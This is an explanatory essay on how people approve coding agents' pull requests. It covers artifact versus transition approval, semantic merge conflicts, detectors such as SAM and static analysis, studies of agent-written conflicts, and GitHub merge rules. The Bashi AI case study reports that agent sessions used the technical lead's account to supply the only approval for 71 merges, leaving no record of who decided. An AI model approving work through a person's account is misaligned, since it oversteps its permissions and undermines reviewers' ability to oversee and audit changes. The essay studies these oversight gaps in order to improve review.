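# Approving what a coding agent's change does, not only what it says

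## What a reviewer approves when an agent proposes a change

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project on someone's behalf. A person usually has to approve the agent's work before it takes effect, and nearly always does so by reading a text, such as a list of changed lines, a file or a command. The effect of that text also depends on things outside it, including the surrounding code, the files it uses, and the settings and data it runs with. Colleagues and other agents keep changing these after the approval as part of ordinary, honest work, so an approved text can end up doing something that nobody approved.

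### From a task to running software

Developers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. A commit is a saved snapshot of the files with its own identifier. A branch is a parallel version of the project where someone can work without disturbing the main one. To bring that work back, they open a pull request, a request to merge one branch into another. GitHub, a platform that hosts repositories, calls the receiving branch the base branch and the branch with the new work the head branch. The base is the version a change is compared with and merged into, and the head is the latest version of the change. Reviewers mostly read the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes relative to one earlier version of the code. Merging applies those lines to the current base, which may no longer be the version used for the diff.

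Two safeguards, automated tests and review, usually come before the merge. The tests run whenever someone adds a commit, a practice called continuous integration. A team can require that the tests pass (a required check) and that a reviewer approve the change before it is merged. After the merge, deployment puts the new code into the product that people use.

In GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer assigns the agent a task, such as a bug report. The agent explores the code, edits files and runs tests in a temporary environment, then opens a single pull request from its branch. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer who assigned the task cannot supply the required approval, so another reviewer must, and by default the repository's automated workflows do not run on the agent's commits until someone clicks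 a button to allow them. The reviewer comments, requests changes or approves. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, an approval signals that the changes are ready to merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can now let a model submit approvals that count toward the required number.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks of agent-driven development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. In a typical case, a pull request of 922 changed lines, with agent markers on all four of its change commits, passed the required check. A script then brought the branch up to date with the base, an engineer approved that final revision, the check passed again, and Manji's account merged the change less than a minute later.

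Agents also ask permission to run individual commands while they work. The user approves one line of text, and the command runs at once. The user can also grant a standing approval, which lets every matching command run later without a prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that people accept 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code.

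### What the record of an approval holds

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists the fields the platform stores for each review. They are few.

| Question about an approval | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Whose account approved? | The account, and its relation to the project |
| What was the verdict? | Approval, request for changes or comment, with optional free text |
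| Which version of the change? | The identifier of one commit |
| When? | The time of submission |
| What did the base contain at that time? | No field |
| Which other code did the reviewer rely on? | No field |
| Which settings, dependencies and data did the reviewer assume? | No field |
| What did the reviewer read, and did a person decide? | No field |

The last gap is the one that troubled Manji. From 3 October 2026, all 263 non-bot merges into the company's main branch had a valid approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them the only valid approval came from an agent session using the lead's account. Nobody can now establish who decided to approve those 71. A smaller episode in the same study bears more directly on context. An engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix to a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub stored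 two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged with the precondition unmet. The approval depended on something outside the diff, and the engineer could record that only in the free text, which does not affect whether a change can merge.

A commit is a snapshot of the whole project, so its identifier fixes the agent's change together with the surrounding code as it stood on the agent's branch. It does not cover later changes to the base. GitHub can dismiss an approval when the agent pushes new commits, but a colleague's merge into the base leaves the agent's branch unchanged. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes this problem in terms of modules, the units that make up a codebase. A task board may show that a reviewer approved task 17 at a certain commit, but not which modules the approval was about. A later edit to an unrelated module then looks the same as a later edit to something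 the approved code depends on, because both came after the approval.

### Artifact approval and transition approval

Let S be the state of the repository, meaning all its files at one moment, and let E be the environment the program runs with: its configuration, external dependencies, infrastructure and data. Let d be a diff, and let S+d be the repository after somebody merges d into S. A prime marks a later state, so S′ is the repository after other people merge their work.

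Artifact approval judges d as a fixed text, whether a diff, a file or a command, regardless of what surrounds it. Transition approval judges how d would change the behaviour of one particular system from its present state, (S, E), to the resulting state, (S+d, E). The context is everything outside the approved text that helps determine its effect. The context delta is whatever has changed in the context since someone wrote, tested or approved the change.

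While S and E stay the same, the difference between the two approvals hardly matters, because a careful reviewer of d will also have thought about the step. If S changes to S′, an artifact approval still applies because d is the same text. A transition approval no longer applies, because the reviewer judged the step from (S, E) to (S+d, E), and the merge would now take the system from (S′, E) to (S′+d, E).

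### The free-shipping example

Suppose an online shop's code has a function, total(), that adds up the prices in a customer's cart and returns the sum in dollars. The owner asks an agent to give free shipping on orders above 100 dollars. The agent reads total(), sees that it returns dollars, and proposes this diff, d, with a test:

```diff
+ def ships_free(cart):
+     return total(cart) > 100

+ def test_small_order_pays_shipping(monkeypatch):
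+     monkeypatch.setattr("shipping.total", lambda cart: 20)  # dollars
+     assert not ships_free(cart=[])
```

The test replaces total() with a stub, a stand-in that always returns 20. Developers routinely do this so that a test of one function does not fail because of a fault in another. The reviewer looks up total(), confirms that it returns dollars, and approves.

While the pull request waits, a colleague merges a different change, c. Sums of money in dollars invite rounding errors, so c makes total() return cents:

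```diff
  def total(cart):
-     return sum(item.price for item in cart)               # dollars
+     return sum(round(item.price * 100) for item in cart)  # cents
```

The colleague updates every caller of total() in the repository, but misses the agent's new function because it is still on an unmerged branch. The repository is now S′, which is S+c. The agent's change then merges without a warning. GitHub defines a merge conflict by overlapping edits, such as two people changing the same line of one file, and these two changes do not touch the same lines.

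| Repository state | total() for a 20-dollar order | 20-dollar order | 120-dollar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 20 | pays shipping | pays shipping |
| S+d | 20 | pays shipping | ships free |
| S′ | 2000 | pays shipping | pays shipping |
| S′+d | 2000 | ships free | ships free |

The reviewer approved the change from the first row to the second, but the merge made the change from the third row to the fourth, so the shop now pays postage on every order above one dollar.

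Neither author could have caught the mistake by reading their own diff more closely, because S+d and S+c are each correct and only their combination is wrong. This is a semantic merge conflict, in which two changes merge without a textual clash but together produce behaviour neither author intended. If the agent's change had landed first, the cents change would have arrived with an out-of-date list of callers, and the shop would have ended up with the same code.

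The agent's tests would still pass if a required check reran them on S′+d, because the stub returns 20 whatever the real total() does. To catch the fault, someone would need to run a test on the merged code that calls the real function on a 20-dollar cart. The same test would have passed on the agent's own branch, where the change works correctly.

### The case for approving a text, and the case against

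Approving a fixed text has advantages. Reviewers in different time zones can be sure they are discussing the same lines, and they can read the whole diff. Nobody can check a whole system's behaviour on every possible input, so in practice any transition approval rests on a sample of that behaviour, such as a set of test results or a trace of one run, and the sample may leave out the 20-dollar order.

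Approving a fixed text also makes the approval auditable. Manji was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company controls its systems, and wanted to know whether each merge had an approval and a passing check on the exact revision merged. Answering this for 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only queries to GitHub. Six merges since 3 October lacked the evidence, all of them into unprotected working branches. The comparison was possible because every approval includes a commit identifier, which an approval of "the system's behaviour as the reviewer understood it" would not provide.

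Merged changes at Anthropic rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At that volume, a rule that every merge reopens every pending approval would also be unworkable, because no approval would last long enough to use.

The first argument against approving a change from its text alone is that the approver wants a particular outcome, and the text can reveal little about it. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to clear out old build products and recompile, and the agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. What "clean" deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace it removes only the build directory, and in another it removes the source code and the repository's history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart, however carefully they read it.

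The two engineers at Bashi AI came to a similar view from experience. One told Manji that review mattered when it "tested the reviewed changes against something outside the diff", such as boundary values, and added little when the reviewer read only the diff. The other had found a test on an agent-built pull request that failed in three of five local runs, although the official check had passed. Two people at one company are weak evidence, but their answers fit the shipping example, where the reviewer needs to know what total() returns today and must look in another file to find out.

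Agents probably make the weakness worse. Osmani observes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that an agent's reasoning is usually thrown away once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct an intent that nobody wrote down. In the shipping example, the agent's crucial assumption survives only as a comment beside the stub. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, which would lead a reviewer to that comment, but the comment was true at the time. A human author who had just written the free-shipping rule might have noticed the cents change and remembered the assumption, but the agent's session had already ended.

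A middle course is to approve a whole snapshot and run exactly that snapshot, so the reviewer approves S+d instead of d. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, recommends this wherever possible but acknowledges that any later change to the repository, related or not, ends the approval. This method also can't express an approval meant to last for weeks while the project keeps changing. If the base has moved before a merge, the merged code is S′+d, a snapshot the reviewer never saw.

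### A problem with several names

"Artifact approval" and "transition approval" are not standard terms, and the idea behind the second has no settled name. Researchers have approached it from separate fields, several of them within a few months in 2026. Wu and colleagues, who work on permission systems for agents, write about consequence-aware approval. Hossen, who works from deployment security, asks whether an approval covers all the files a run is configured to read. Tiwari and colleagues borrow from build systems, which have long needed a way to tell when an old result is still valid. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses the phrase "approval-to-execution gap".

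*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the problem as one of concurrency and gives an example with the same structure as the shop. In it, 9 credits of a 10-credit budget are already spent, and two agents each ask to spend one more. Both checks read 9, so both requests succeed and spending reaches 11. Each check was correct about the state it read. A human approver who takes an hour to answer only lengthens the interval in which this can happen.

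*Approved Too Late* (2026) studied self-adaptive systems, which are programs that adjust their own operation as conditions change. In five simulated environments, it compared verdicts on proposed actions with the verdicts the same actions would receive after a fixed shift in time. Between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts changed, depending on the environment. Because the shift was the same in all five, an approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it still holds. The percentages will not transfer to code review, but the point about age very likely does.

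### Three ways the context moves

The code around a change can move, as it did in the shop: d waits while S becomes S′.

When a reviewer approves a file already in the repository, or a command to be run there, the other files it loads can also change afterward. Hossen describes a deployment file whose only substantive instruction is to create whatever cloud resources a certain directory describes. A reviewer approves the deployment file, somebody later edits a file in the directory, and the next run grants permissions the reviewer never saw, even though the deployment file itself is unchanged.

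The environment can also change, from E to E′, while every file in the repository stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of a payment that is approved before the company blocks the invoice's vendor. The shop could have the same kind of problem even if total() had kept returning dollars. Suppose the shop opens in Japan and an operator switches the currency in its database to yen. The function now correctly returns yen, but every order above 100 yen, which is well under a dollar, ships free.

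## Changes that merge cleanly and break each other

Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, merged the shop's two changes cleanly because it compares only lines of text. Researchers have studied this weakness since the 1980s, long before coding agents existed, so most of the evidence comes from human developers. Nearly all the evidence is from Java projects.

### How Git combines two versions

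To merge two versions of a file, Git first finds the most recent version that both descend from. Researchers call this ancestor the base, the two edited versions left and right, and the result merged. "Common base" is a safer name for the ancestor because it differs from GitHub's base branch, which has usually changed by the time of the merge. In the shop, the common base is S, left is S+d (the agent's branch), right is S′ (the repository after the cents change) and merged is S′+d.

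Git lines up the two edited versions, left and right, against their common base, matching as many unchanged lines as it can. Where only one side changed a stretch of lines, Git takes that side's version. Where both sides changed it in different ways, Git reports a conflict and a person has to choose. This is called a three-way merge because it uses the base as well as the two edited versions. Without the base, Git could not determine whether one author had deleted a line or the other had added it.

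In *On the Correctness of Software Merge*, Mori and Hashimoto (2025) use a recipe to show how Git can report a conflict between compatible edits. The original recipe has three lines: heat the oil, stir-fry chicken, add vegetables. One cook inserts soy sauce and seasoning after the chicken, and the other changes the chicken to pork. Any reader could combine the two edits, but Git reports a conflict because they touch neighbouring lines. Such false alarms are fairly common. In *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects*, Shen, Gulzar and colleagues (2023) inspected 385 textual conflicts and found that 65 came from edits to adjacent lines that did not overlap.

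Missing a real conflict is worse for a reviewer than raising a false alarm. If two edits are in different files, or a few untouched lines separate them, Git applies both without checking whether one breaks the other. Some newer merge tools compare the grammatical structure of the code instead of its lines. This removes many false alarms, but the tools can still miss real conflicts, because a grammatically valid program can do the wrong thing, such as charge the wrong postage.

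### Textual, build, test and behavioural conflicts

Researchers usually classify conflicts by the stage at which they appear. A textual conflict stops the merge. In a build conflict, the code merges but does not compile, as when one developer adds a required argument to a function while another adds a call without it. In a test conflict, the merged code builds but fails a test, even though each branch passed its tests. In a behavioural conflict, the merged program builds but does something the developers did not intend, so test conflicts are the behavioural conflicts that an existing test catches.

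The stage at which a conflict appears depends on the language as well as the mistake. If the shop's code were in Java and gave dollars and cents separate types, the compiler would reject the merged code, making the fault a build conflict. Python does not check function calls before the program runs, so even a call to a function that no longer exists can go unnoticed until a customer triggers it. Some researchers count build conflicts as semantic and others reserve the word for conflicts in behaviour, so their totals are not always comparable.

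### A definition of interference

Lira, Borba and colleagues (2025), in *RefFilter*, define interference in a way that requires no opinion about what anyone intended. Run all four versions from the same starting conditions and look at one piece of program state, x, such as a variable, an array or a field of an object. Let V_B, V_L, V_R and V_M be the value of x after running the common base, left, right and merged versions. The two changes interfere on x if any of these conditions holds:

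- **Type I, divergent updates:** V_B, V_L and V_R all differ from one another.
- **Type II, non-preserving integration:** one side changed x and the merged version does not keep that side's value. Either V_L ≠ V_B and V_L ≠ V_M, or V_R ≠ V_B and V_R ≠ V_M.
- **Type III, emergent divergence:** neither side changed x, but the merged version has a new value. V_B = V_L = V_R, and V_M ≠ V_B.

Every Type I case is also a Type II case. If left and right give x two different new values, the merged value cannot equal both, so at least one is lost. Type I cases are those in which no merge could have kept both values.

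*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example modelled on a real merge in a Java library. A method called cleanText() tidies a string by removing repeated words, then removing comments, then calling normalizeWhitespace() to reduce each run of spaces to one. The method that removes repeated words, removeDuplicatedWords(), also calls normalizeWhitespace(), so the program does that job twice. Two developers notice the redundancy at about the same time. One deletes the call in cleanText(), and the other deletes the call in removeDuplicatedWords(). The deletions are several lines apart, so Git applies both.

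With the input `the_the__dog`, where each underscore stands for a space, the four versions give these results:

| Version | Remaining calls to normalizeWhitespace() | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common base | Two | `the_dog` |
| Left | One, in removeDuplicatedWords() | `the_dog` |
| Right | One, in cleanText() | `the_dog` |
| Merged | None | `the__dog` |

This is Type III interference. Both developers were tidying the code without changing its behaviour, and a reviewer would have been right to approve either diff on its own.

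The shop's fault is also Type III if x is the postage on a 20-dollar order. The customer pays that postage in the common base, left and right versions but not in the merged one. There is no interference if x is the postage on a 120-dollar order, because the agent made that order ship free and it still ships free in the merged version. There is also none if x is the value that total() returns, because only the colleague changed that value and the merged version keeps the change. Someone who checked only total(), or only a large order, would miss the fault.

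### Interference that nobody minds

Whether interference is a conflict depends on what the changes were meant to do. Da Silva and colleagues use a definition from a 1989 paper by Horwitz and colleagues, in which two changes conflict when the merged program fails to satisfy both of the changes' separate specifications. Developers rarely write such specifications down, so tools look for interference and leave a person to judge whether it matters.

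*Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* (Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva, 2025) has another version of cleanText(), in which the two changes are far apart. The method at first only removes comments. Left adds a step at the top that reduces runs of spaces, and right adds a step at the bottom that removes repeated words. The last row below, which is not in the paper, shows what would happen if the two new steps ran in the opposite order.

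| Version | Result for `HELLO__HELLO__WORLD` |
|---|---|
| Common base | `HELLO__HELLO__WORLD` |
| Left | `HELLO_HELLO_WORLD` |
| Right | `HELLO____WORLD` |
| Merged, spaces first | `HELLO__WORLD` |
| Merged, repeated words first | `HELLO_WORLD` |

Git's merged code handles the spaces first, so removing the repeated word leaves a double space behind, which is a real conflict. The opposite order gives the output both developers presumably wanted. But the common base, left and right values all differ in either case, so both the good merge and the bad one count as Type I interference under the formal definition.

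A merge can also go wrong when neither change interferes with the other. *Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts* gives an invented example in which one developer writes a function to parse input and another writes one to sanitise it. They plan for the parser to call the sanitiser once both are merged, but nobody adds the call. The merged program preserves each branch's behaviour, so no rule about preserving behaviour can detect the mistake.

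### How often it happens

Published counts vary widely, mostly because the researchers looked in different places.

| Study | Where the researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2019 | 35 open-source projects | 204 conflicts in 15 of them: 100 textual, 100 build, 4 behavioural |
| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | 117,218 merges in 208 Java projects | 15,886 merges with textual conflicts, 79 with build conflicts, 33 with test conflicts |
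| *Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts* | 500 suspicious merges in 152 Java projects | 50 conflicts the compiler catches, 5 behavioural |
| Da Silva and colleagues, 2023 | 85 pairs of changes to the same method, constructor or field | 28 pairs that interfere |

The 2019 figures come from a collection of conflicts that Shen, Xiao and colleagues assembled for study in *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2019). They sampled 100 textual conflicts from a much larger number. Automatic building and testing found few conflicts of the other kinds, so they also searched for those by hand. The proportions in the collection therefore don't show how often each kind occurs.

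The 2023 survey found a textual conflict in about one merge in seven and a build or test conflict in about one in a thousand. The second rate is probably much too low. The researchers tried to build a merged version only if Git had produced one and both branches built on their own, and they ran the tests only if both branches also passed theirs. Old versions of a project often no longer build, and a merge excluded for that reason still counts among the 117,218 merges but can't count among the 79 or the 33 conflicts. A test conflict is also detected only if a test exercises the two changes together, so the shop's merge, with its stubbed test, would have counted as clean.

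*Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts* relied on people reading the code, which can reveal faults that no test covers. A random sample would have contained almost no behavioural conflicts, so the researchers selected merges that were more likely to have them. In each one, both branches had changed the same file or line, the next commit looked like a bug fix, and that fix touched something the merge had changed. Even then, only 1% of the merges had a behavioural conflict. The researchers conclude that such conflicts are rare and hard to find even in hindsight. Their selection accounts for part of the rarity, because it excluded conflicts that went unnoticed for a month or forever.

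Da Silva and colleagues found interference in a third of their pairs of changes, partly because two developers had changed the same piece of code in every pair and many pairs came from earlier studies of interference. Their figure is also higher than a count of conflicts would be, because interference is more common than conflict.

All four studies searched finished merges. If a developer updates a branch and fixes a problem before merging, the history may show no conflict. A team that squashes each pull request into a single commit leaves no two-parent merge to find. Crystal, a tool Brun and colleagues presented in 2011, looks for conflicts earlier by merging developers' branches in the background while they are still working, then building and testing the result. The two Shen studies took the same merge, build and test steps from Crystal but applied them to old merges. In 2013 Brun and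 colleagues reported that conflicts between collaborators were frequent and costly.

Together, the studies suggest that behavioural conflicts occur in few merges, perhaps well under one in a hundred, but none of them measured how many go unnoticed. Anthropic has tens of thousands of merges a day, so even a rate of one in a thousand would mean dozens of conflicts a day.

### Using generated tests as specifications

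Da Silva and colleagues built a tool, SAM, that works around the lack of written specifications. It treats a unit test as a partial specification, one that fixes what the program should do for a particular input. After Git merges two branches of a Java project without a textual conflict, SAM works through five steps:

1. It lists the methods, constructors and fields that both branches changed. If there are none, it stops.
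2. It builds the common base, left, right and merged versions.
3. It runs test generators on left and right. These are programs that call the code with many inputs and turn the results into tests.
4. It runs every generated test on all four versions, ignoring any test that cannot run properly or gives varying results.
5. It reports a conflict if a test shows one of the patterns below.

| What the merge lost | Common base | Left | Right | Merged |
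|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left's change | Fails | Passes | Either | Fails |
| Right's change | Fails | Either | Passes | Fails |
| Behaviour that both sides kept | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the first cleanText() example, a test that checks the output for double spaces passes on the common base, left and right versions but fails on the merged version. SAM therefore reports that the merge lost behaviour that both sides had kept.

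In HikariCP, a Java library that manages database connections, SAM found a conflict like the one in the shop. One developer had made a step depend on a counter called retries being zero, while another had changed the counter's starting value. A generated test that expected 10 connections passed on the second developer's branch but failed on the common base, which gave 12, and on the merged version, which gave −30.

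SAM detected 9 of the study's 28 interfering pairs, a recall of 32%. It raised 3 false alarms among the other 57 pairs, so 9 of its 12 reports were correct, a precision of 75%. An alarm from SAM is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that two changes don't interfere. The researchers used four generators and gave each one five minutes per version of the code, so a typical case needed 16 test suites and up to 80 minutes of generation. Two of the generators together would have found all nine conflicts.

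SAM would not have caught the shop's fault. The agent added ships_free() and the colleague changed total(), so no function changed on both sides and SAM would stop at its first step. Even without that step, SAM would discard any generated test that called ships_free(), because the test could not run on the common base or the colleague's version, where the function does not exist. SAM could catch the fault only by testing an older function that exists in all four versions, such as the checkout. Most of the studies of automatic detectors also cover only conflicts in which both sides changed the same method, so their recall figures may not carry over to conflicts between methods.

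Barbosa and colleagues added a language model, Code Llama 70B, to the test generators in a later version of the tool. Its tests found one conflict that the earlier generators had missed. Generating them took a lot of computation, and on complex code many did not compile. Current models are far more capable and would probably write more usable tests, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

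### Reading the code without running it

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The Pernambuco group's lightweight version needs only the merged code, with each changed line labeled by the side it came from, and looks for connections between the two sides. One check looks for data flow, where a value set by one developer's line reaches a line the other developer changed. Another, called override assignment, looks for lines from both developers that write to the same variable or field with no write from the original code in between. A third looks for control dependence, where one developer's line determines whether the other's runs.

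A data-flow check would in principle flag the shop's merge, because the value that the colleague's line returns flows into the agent's comparison. But the researchers run these checks mainly where both sides changed the same method, because elsewhere it takes more work to determine where the analysis should start.

The group tests its analyses on 99 pairs of changes from 32 Java projects. People who read the code judged that 28 of the pairs interfere. Plain static analysis finds more of the interference than SAM but raises far more false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two were tested on overlapping but not identical samples.

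| Method | Interfering pairs found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tests (SAM) | 9 of 28 | 9 of 12 |
| Static analysis | 15 of 28 | 15 of 47 |
| Static analysis with refactoring filter | 14 of 28 | 14 of 36 |

About two in three alarms from plain static analysis are false, so developers are likely to start ignoring them. A tool that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would classify 71 of the 99 pairs correctly, compared with 54 for the static analysis.

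RefFilter, the tool in the last row, tries to remove false alarms caused by refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In Lira and colleagues' example, one developer moves a tax calculation into a separate method while another changes the discount rule. The static analysis raises an alarm because data flows from the discount to the tax, but the move didn't depend on the discount. RefFilter runs two existing programs that recognise refactorings and drops an alarm if all the lines contributed to it by one side of the merge are refactorings. On the 99 pairs, this cut false alarms from 32 to 22 but also removed one correct alarm. The filter took a median of 9 seconds, though a few slow cases raised the mean to 168 seconds. On a larger set of 1,087 merges, it dropped 91 of 425 alarms, and a manual check found that it was right to drop 68 of them.

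RefFilter assumes that a change which preserves behaviour cannot interfere with another. That assumption fails in the first cleanText() example, where each deletion preserved behaviour on its own but the two together did not. If the recognisers classed either deletion as a refactoring, RefFilter would discard a correct alarm.

The best set of checks depends on whether a team most needs to avoid false alarms or missed conflicts. *Comparing static analyses for improved semantic conflict detection* (Santos de Jesus, Borba and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of nine analyses on labelled merges from 32 projects. It reports better precision than previous methods from some combinations and better recall from others. The group's earlier work raised an alarm whenever any one of four analyses did, which produced many false positives.

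A more precise analysis does not necessarily help. *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection* (Barbosa, Borba and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the override-assignment check. The simple version compares the names and types of what two lines write to. The other uses pointer analysis to work out which objects a variable can refer to when the program runs. Suppose two developers add calls that write to the same field, `fixes`, in one kind of report but to separate fields in another. The simple version raises an alarm whichever kind the program uses, while pointer analysis raises one only if the program creates the first kind.

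On the 99 pairs, pointer analysis reduced false alarms by 44% and cut the number of runs that exceeded the five-minute limit by more than 94%. It also increased missed conflicts by 28.6%. Java programs can create objects indirectly, and when the analysis cannot trace this, it treats some code that does run as unreachable. The researchers consider the increase in missed conflicts prohibitive and suggest a hybrid of the two versions.

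### Comparing versions symbolically

Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs. For each path through the code, it records the conditions for taking that path and the result. *Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts* gives the example of a division function that checks twice whether the divisor y is zero. Each branch removes a different check as redundant, so the merged function has none. For the common base and for each branch, the method produces two descriptions: if y = 0 the result is 0, and if y ≠ 0 the result is x/y. For the merged version it produces only x/y, with no condition. A constraint solver, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent, then looks for behaviour that the merged version has lost and reports the missing zero case.

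Unlike a generated test, this covers every input that leads down a given path. The prototype is still far from practical use. Someone has to choose the method to analyse and write code to start the analysis there. The researchers found five real behavioural conflicts among their 500 merges, and the prototype could not process two of them. It reported lost behaviour in the other three, but in one of those the number of reports stayed the same after the developers had fixed the fault. The published results do not cover the conflict-free merges, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

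### When the authors are agents

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), a large study of merge conflicts in coding agents' work, covers only textual conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge collected 142,652 unmerged pull requests, open or closed, from five agents. They could replay the merge for 107,026, of which 29,609 (27.67%) conflicted with the base branch. Rates ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for OpenAI Codex. Pull requests with around 2 changed lines conflicted about 10% of the time, and those with around 25 changed lines nearly 30% of the time.

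The overall rate is hard to generalise from. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged pull requests because Git keeps no record of conflicts that someone resolved before the merge. The remaining pull requests are ones nobody wanted or nobody had got to yet, and some developers abandon a pull request because it conflicts. The rate for all agent pull requests is therefore probably lower. The study also has no matching sample of human work, so it cannot show whether agents cause more conflicts than people do.

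Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, measured how often two agent pull requests conflict with each other. In their data, which run from December 2024 to July 2025, 79.4% of agent pull requests were open at the same time as another one in the same repository. They took one such pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two changes. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs written by the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs written by two different kinds. The second figure rests on only 115 pairs, and repositories that use several agents may differ from the rest in other ways, so mixing agents may not be what doubled the rate. Pairs written by different kinds of agent also made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs.

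Neither study compares parallel work with the same tasks done one after another, so we can't tell from them how much parallel agents raise the conflict rate. Parallel agents certainly create more opportunities for conflict. Ten open pull requests form 45 pairs, and if a fifth of those conflicted, as in the same-agent sample, nine pairs would conflict. Building and testing every pair soon becomes impractical. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that information about the repository's lineage helps choose which checks to run first. Merge queues avoid the problem by testing changes in the order they are due to land.

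The best evidence on behavioural conflicts between agents comes from Xia, Wu and Park's *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026). They had agents write two changes from the same starting version, without seeing each other's work, and ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined. They counted only tests that passed with each change alone and failed with both. In their opening example, the changes conflict without altering any function's inputs or outputs. One agent speeds up a price lookup by saving a copy of each price it reads, and makes the existing update function discard outdated copies. The other adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. If a bulk update changes a saved price from 100 to 80, the lookup still returns 100 because the outdated copy was never discarded.

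The results depended heavily on where the tasks came from. Interference occurred in 1 of 834 runs on 417 pairs of real pull requests from Django, a Python web framework. It occurred in 105 of 108 runs on tasks constructed for the study around 12 real Django functions. In these tasks, one change renamed a function, added a required argument or altered what it returned, while an agent wrote code that used the function.

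Neither figure estimates how often this happens in practice, as Xia and colleagues point out. The Django pull requests had already been reviewed, and their developers may have removed any incompatibility before merging. The tests came from those same pull requests, so they were unlikely to check how two changes interact. The constructed tasks, by contrast, made a clash nearly unavoidable. The second result does show that a capable agent, here GPT-5.5, will rely on an outdated version of a function if nobody tells it about the change, and that Git will merge the result cleanly.

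Giving the agent a short, accurate description of the other change helped a great deal, and 89 of the 108 runs avoided the failure. But the researchers generated that description from a finished change, whereas agents working at the same time would have only plans and unfinished code to share. In one exchange from *CooperBench* (2026), two agents discussed their edits to the same file, and one predicted that the changes would combine cleanly. Git reported no conflicts, but the merged file was missing one agent's functions, and the program failed when it tried to import them.

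Knowing where two changes conflict may also help little without knowing what the code is for. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same class, one storing its data as lists and the other as dictionaries, and a third agent had to combine them. The third agent's code passed 30 of 31 tests when it had the full specification, but only 2 when all it had was an accurate report of the conflicts.

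## What happens to an approval when the code underneath it moves

Most teams rely on their code platform's merge rules to stop a bad combination of changes from being merged. Each rule ties an approval or a test result to one version of the repository. An approval is stale when the version about to merge, or its context, differs from what was approved. GitHub's rules stop some stale approvals and allow others, and the shop's free-shipping fault can be merged under all of them unless somebody has written a test that catches it.

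### Which version each rule covers

GitHub records which commit a reviewer approved, but unless a further rule prevents it, the approval still counts after the author adds commits. At Bashi AI, the startup in Manji's study, administrators could at first merge despite a stale approval, and 22 early merges had approval only for an earlier revision.

If a team has GitHub dismiss approvals whenever the head changes, an approval always applies to the latest version of the agent's branch. This setting doesn't help the shop, where only the base has changed.

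A stricter rule requires the branch to be up to date, meaning it contains everything in the base. Once the cents change lands, somebody has to merge the base into the agent's branch before the agent's change can go in. The head then becomes S′+d, and the tests run on that version. If the team also uses dismissal, the reviewer has to approve S′+d.

A merge queue does not change the agent's branch. For each approved pull request, it builds a temporary version from the latest base, any changes ahead in the queue, and the change itself. It runs the required checks on that version and merges the change only if they pass. The tests therefore cover S′+d, although the reviewer approved S+d.

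| Rule | Version approved | Version tested | Result with the stubbed test | Result with a test of the real total() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a named commit | S+d, or an earlier draft | S+d | Fault merges | Fault merges |
| Dismissal when the head changes | S+d | S+d | Fault merges | Fault merges |
| Up-to-date branch, with dismissal | S′+d | S′+d | Fault merges unless the reviewer rereads total() | Tests block it |
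| Merge queue | S+d | S′+d | Fault merges | Tests block it |

The last column assumes that someone has added a test like this one:

```python
def test_20_dollar_order_pays_shipping():
    assert not ships_free([Item(price=20)])
```

This test passes on S+d and fails on S′+d. The up-to-date rule and the merge queue both rerun the project's tests on the right code, but neither adds a test. With the real test in place, the order of the two changes doesn't matter much. If the free-shipping rule had landed first, the failure would have blocked the cents change, and its author would have found the caller they had missed.

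A test result also belongs to one commit, and a tool can easily look up the wrong result. On 1 October, Bashi AI's merge script recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed the required check, and the check had not started on the fourth. The script had read a summary status for the whole pull request instead of the required check on the commit it was about to merge.

### 106 dismissed approvals at Bashi AI

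Manji's study covers the 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. It links 657 of them to agents, 229 through explicit markers and the rest because they came from the technical lead's account, which agent sessions used for nearly everything. From 28 September, the team's rules required every merge into the main branch to have a passing check and an approval from a second account, and any change to the head commit dismissed the approval. The team suspended enforcement for some merges before 3 October.

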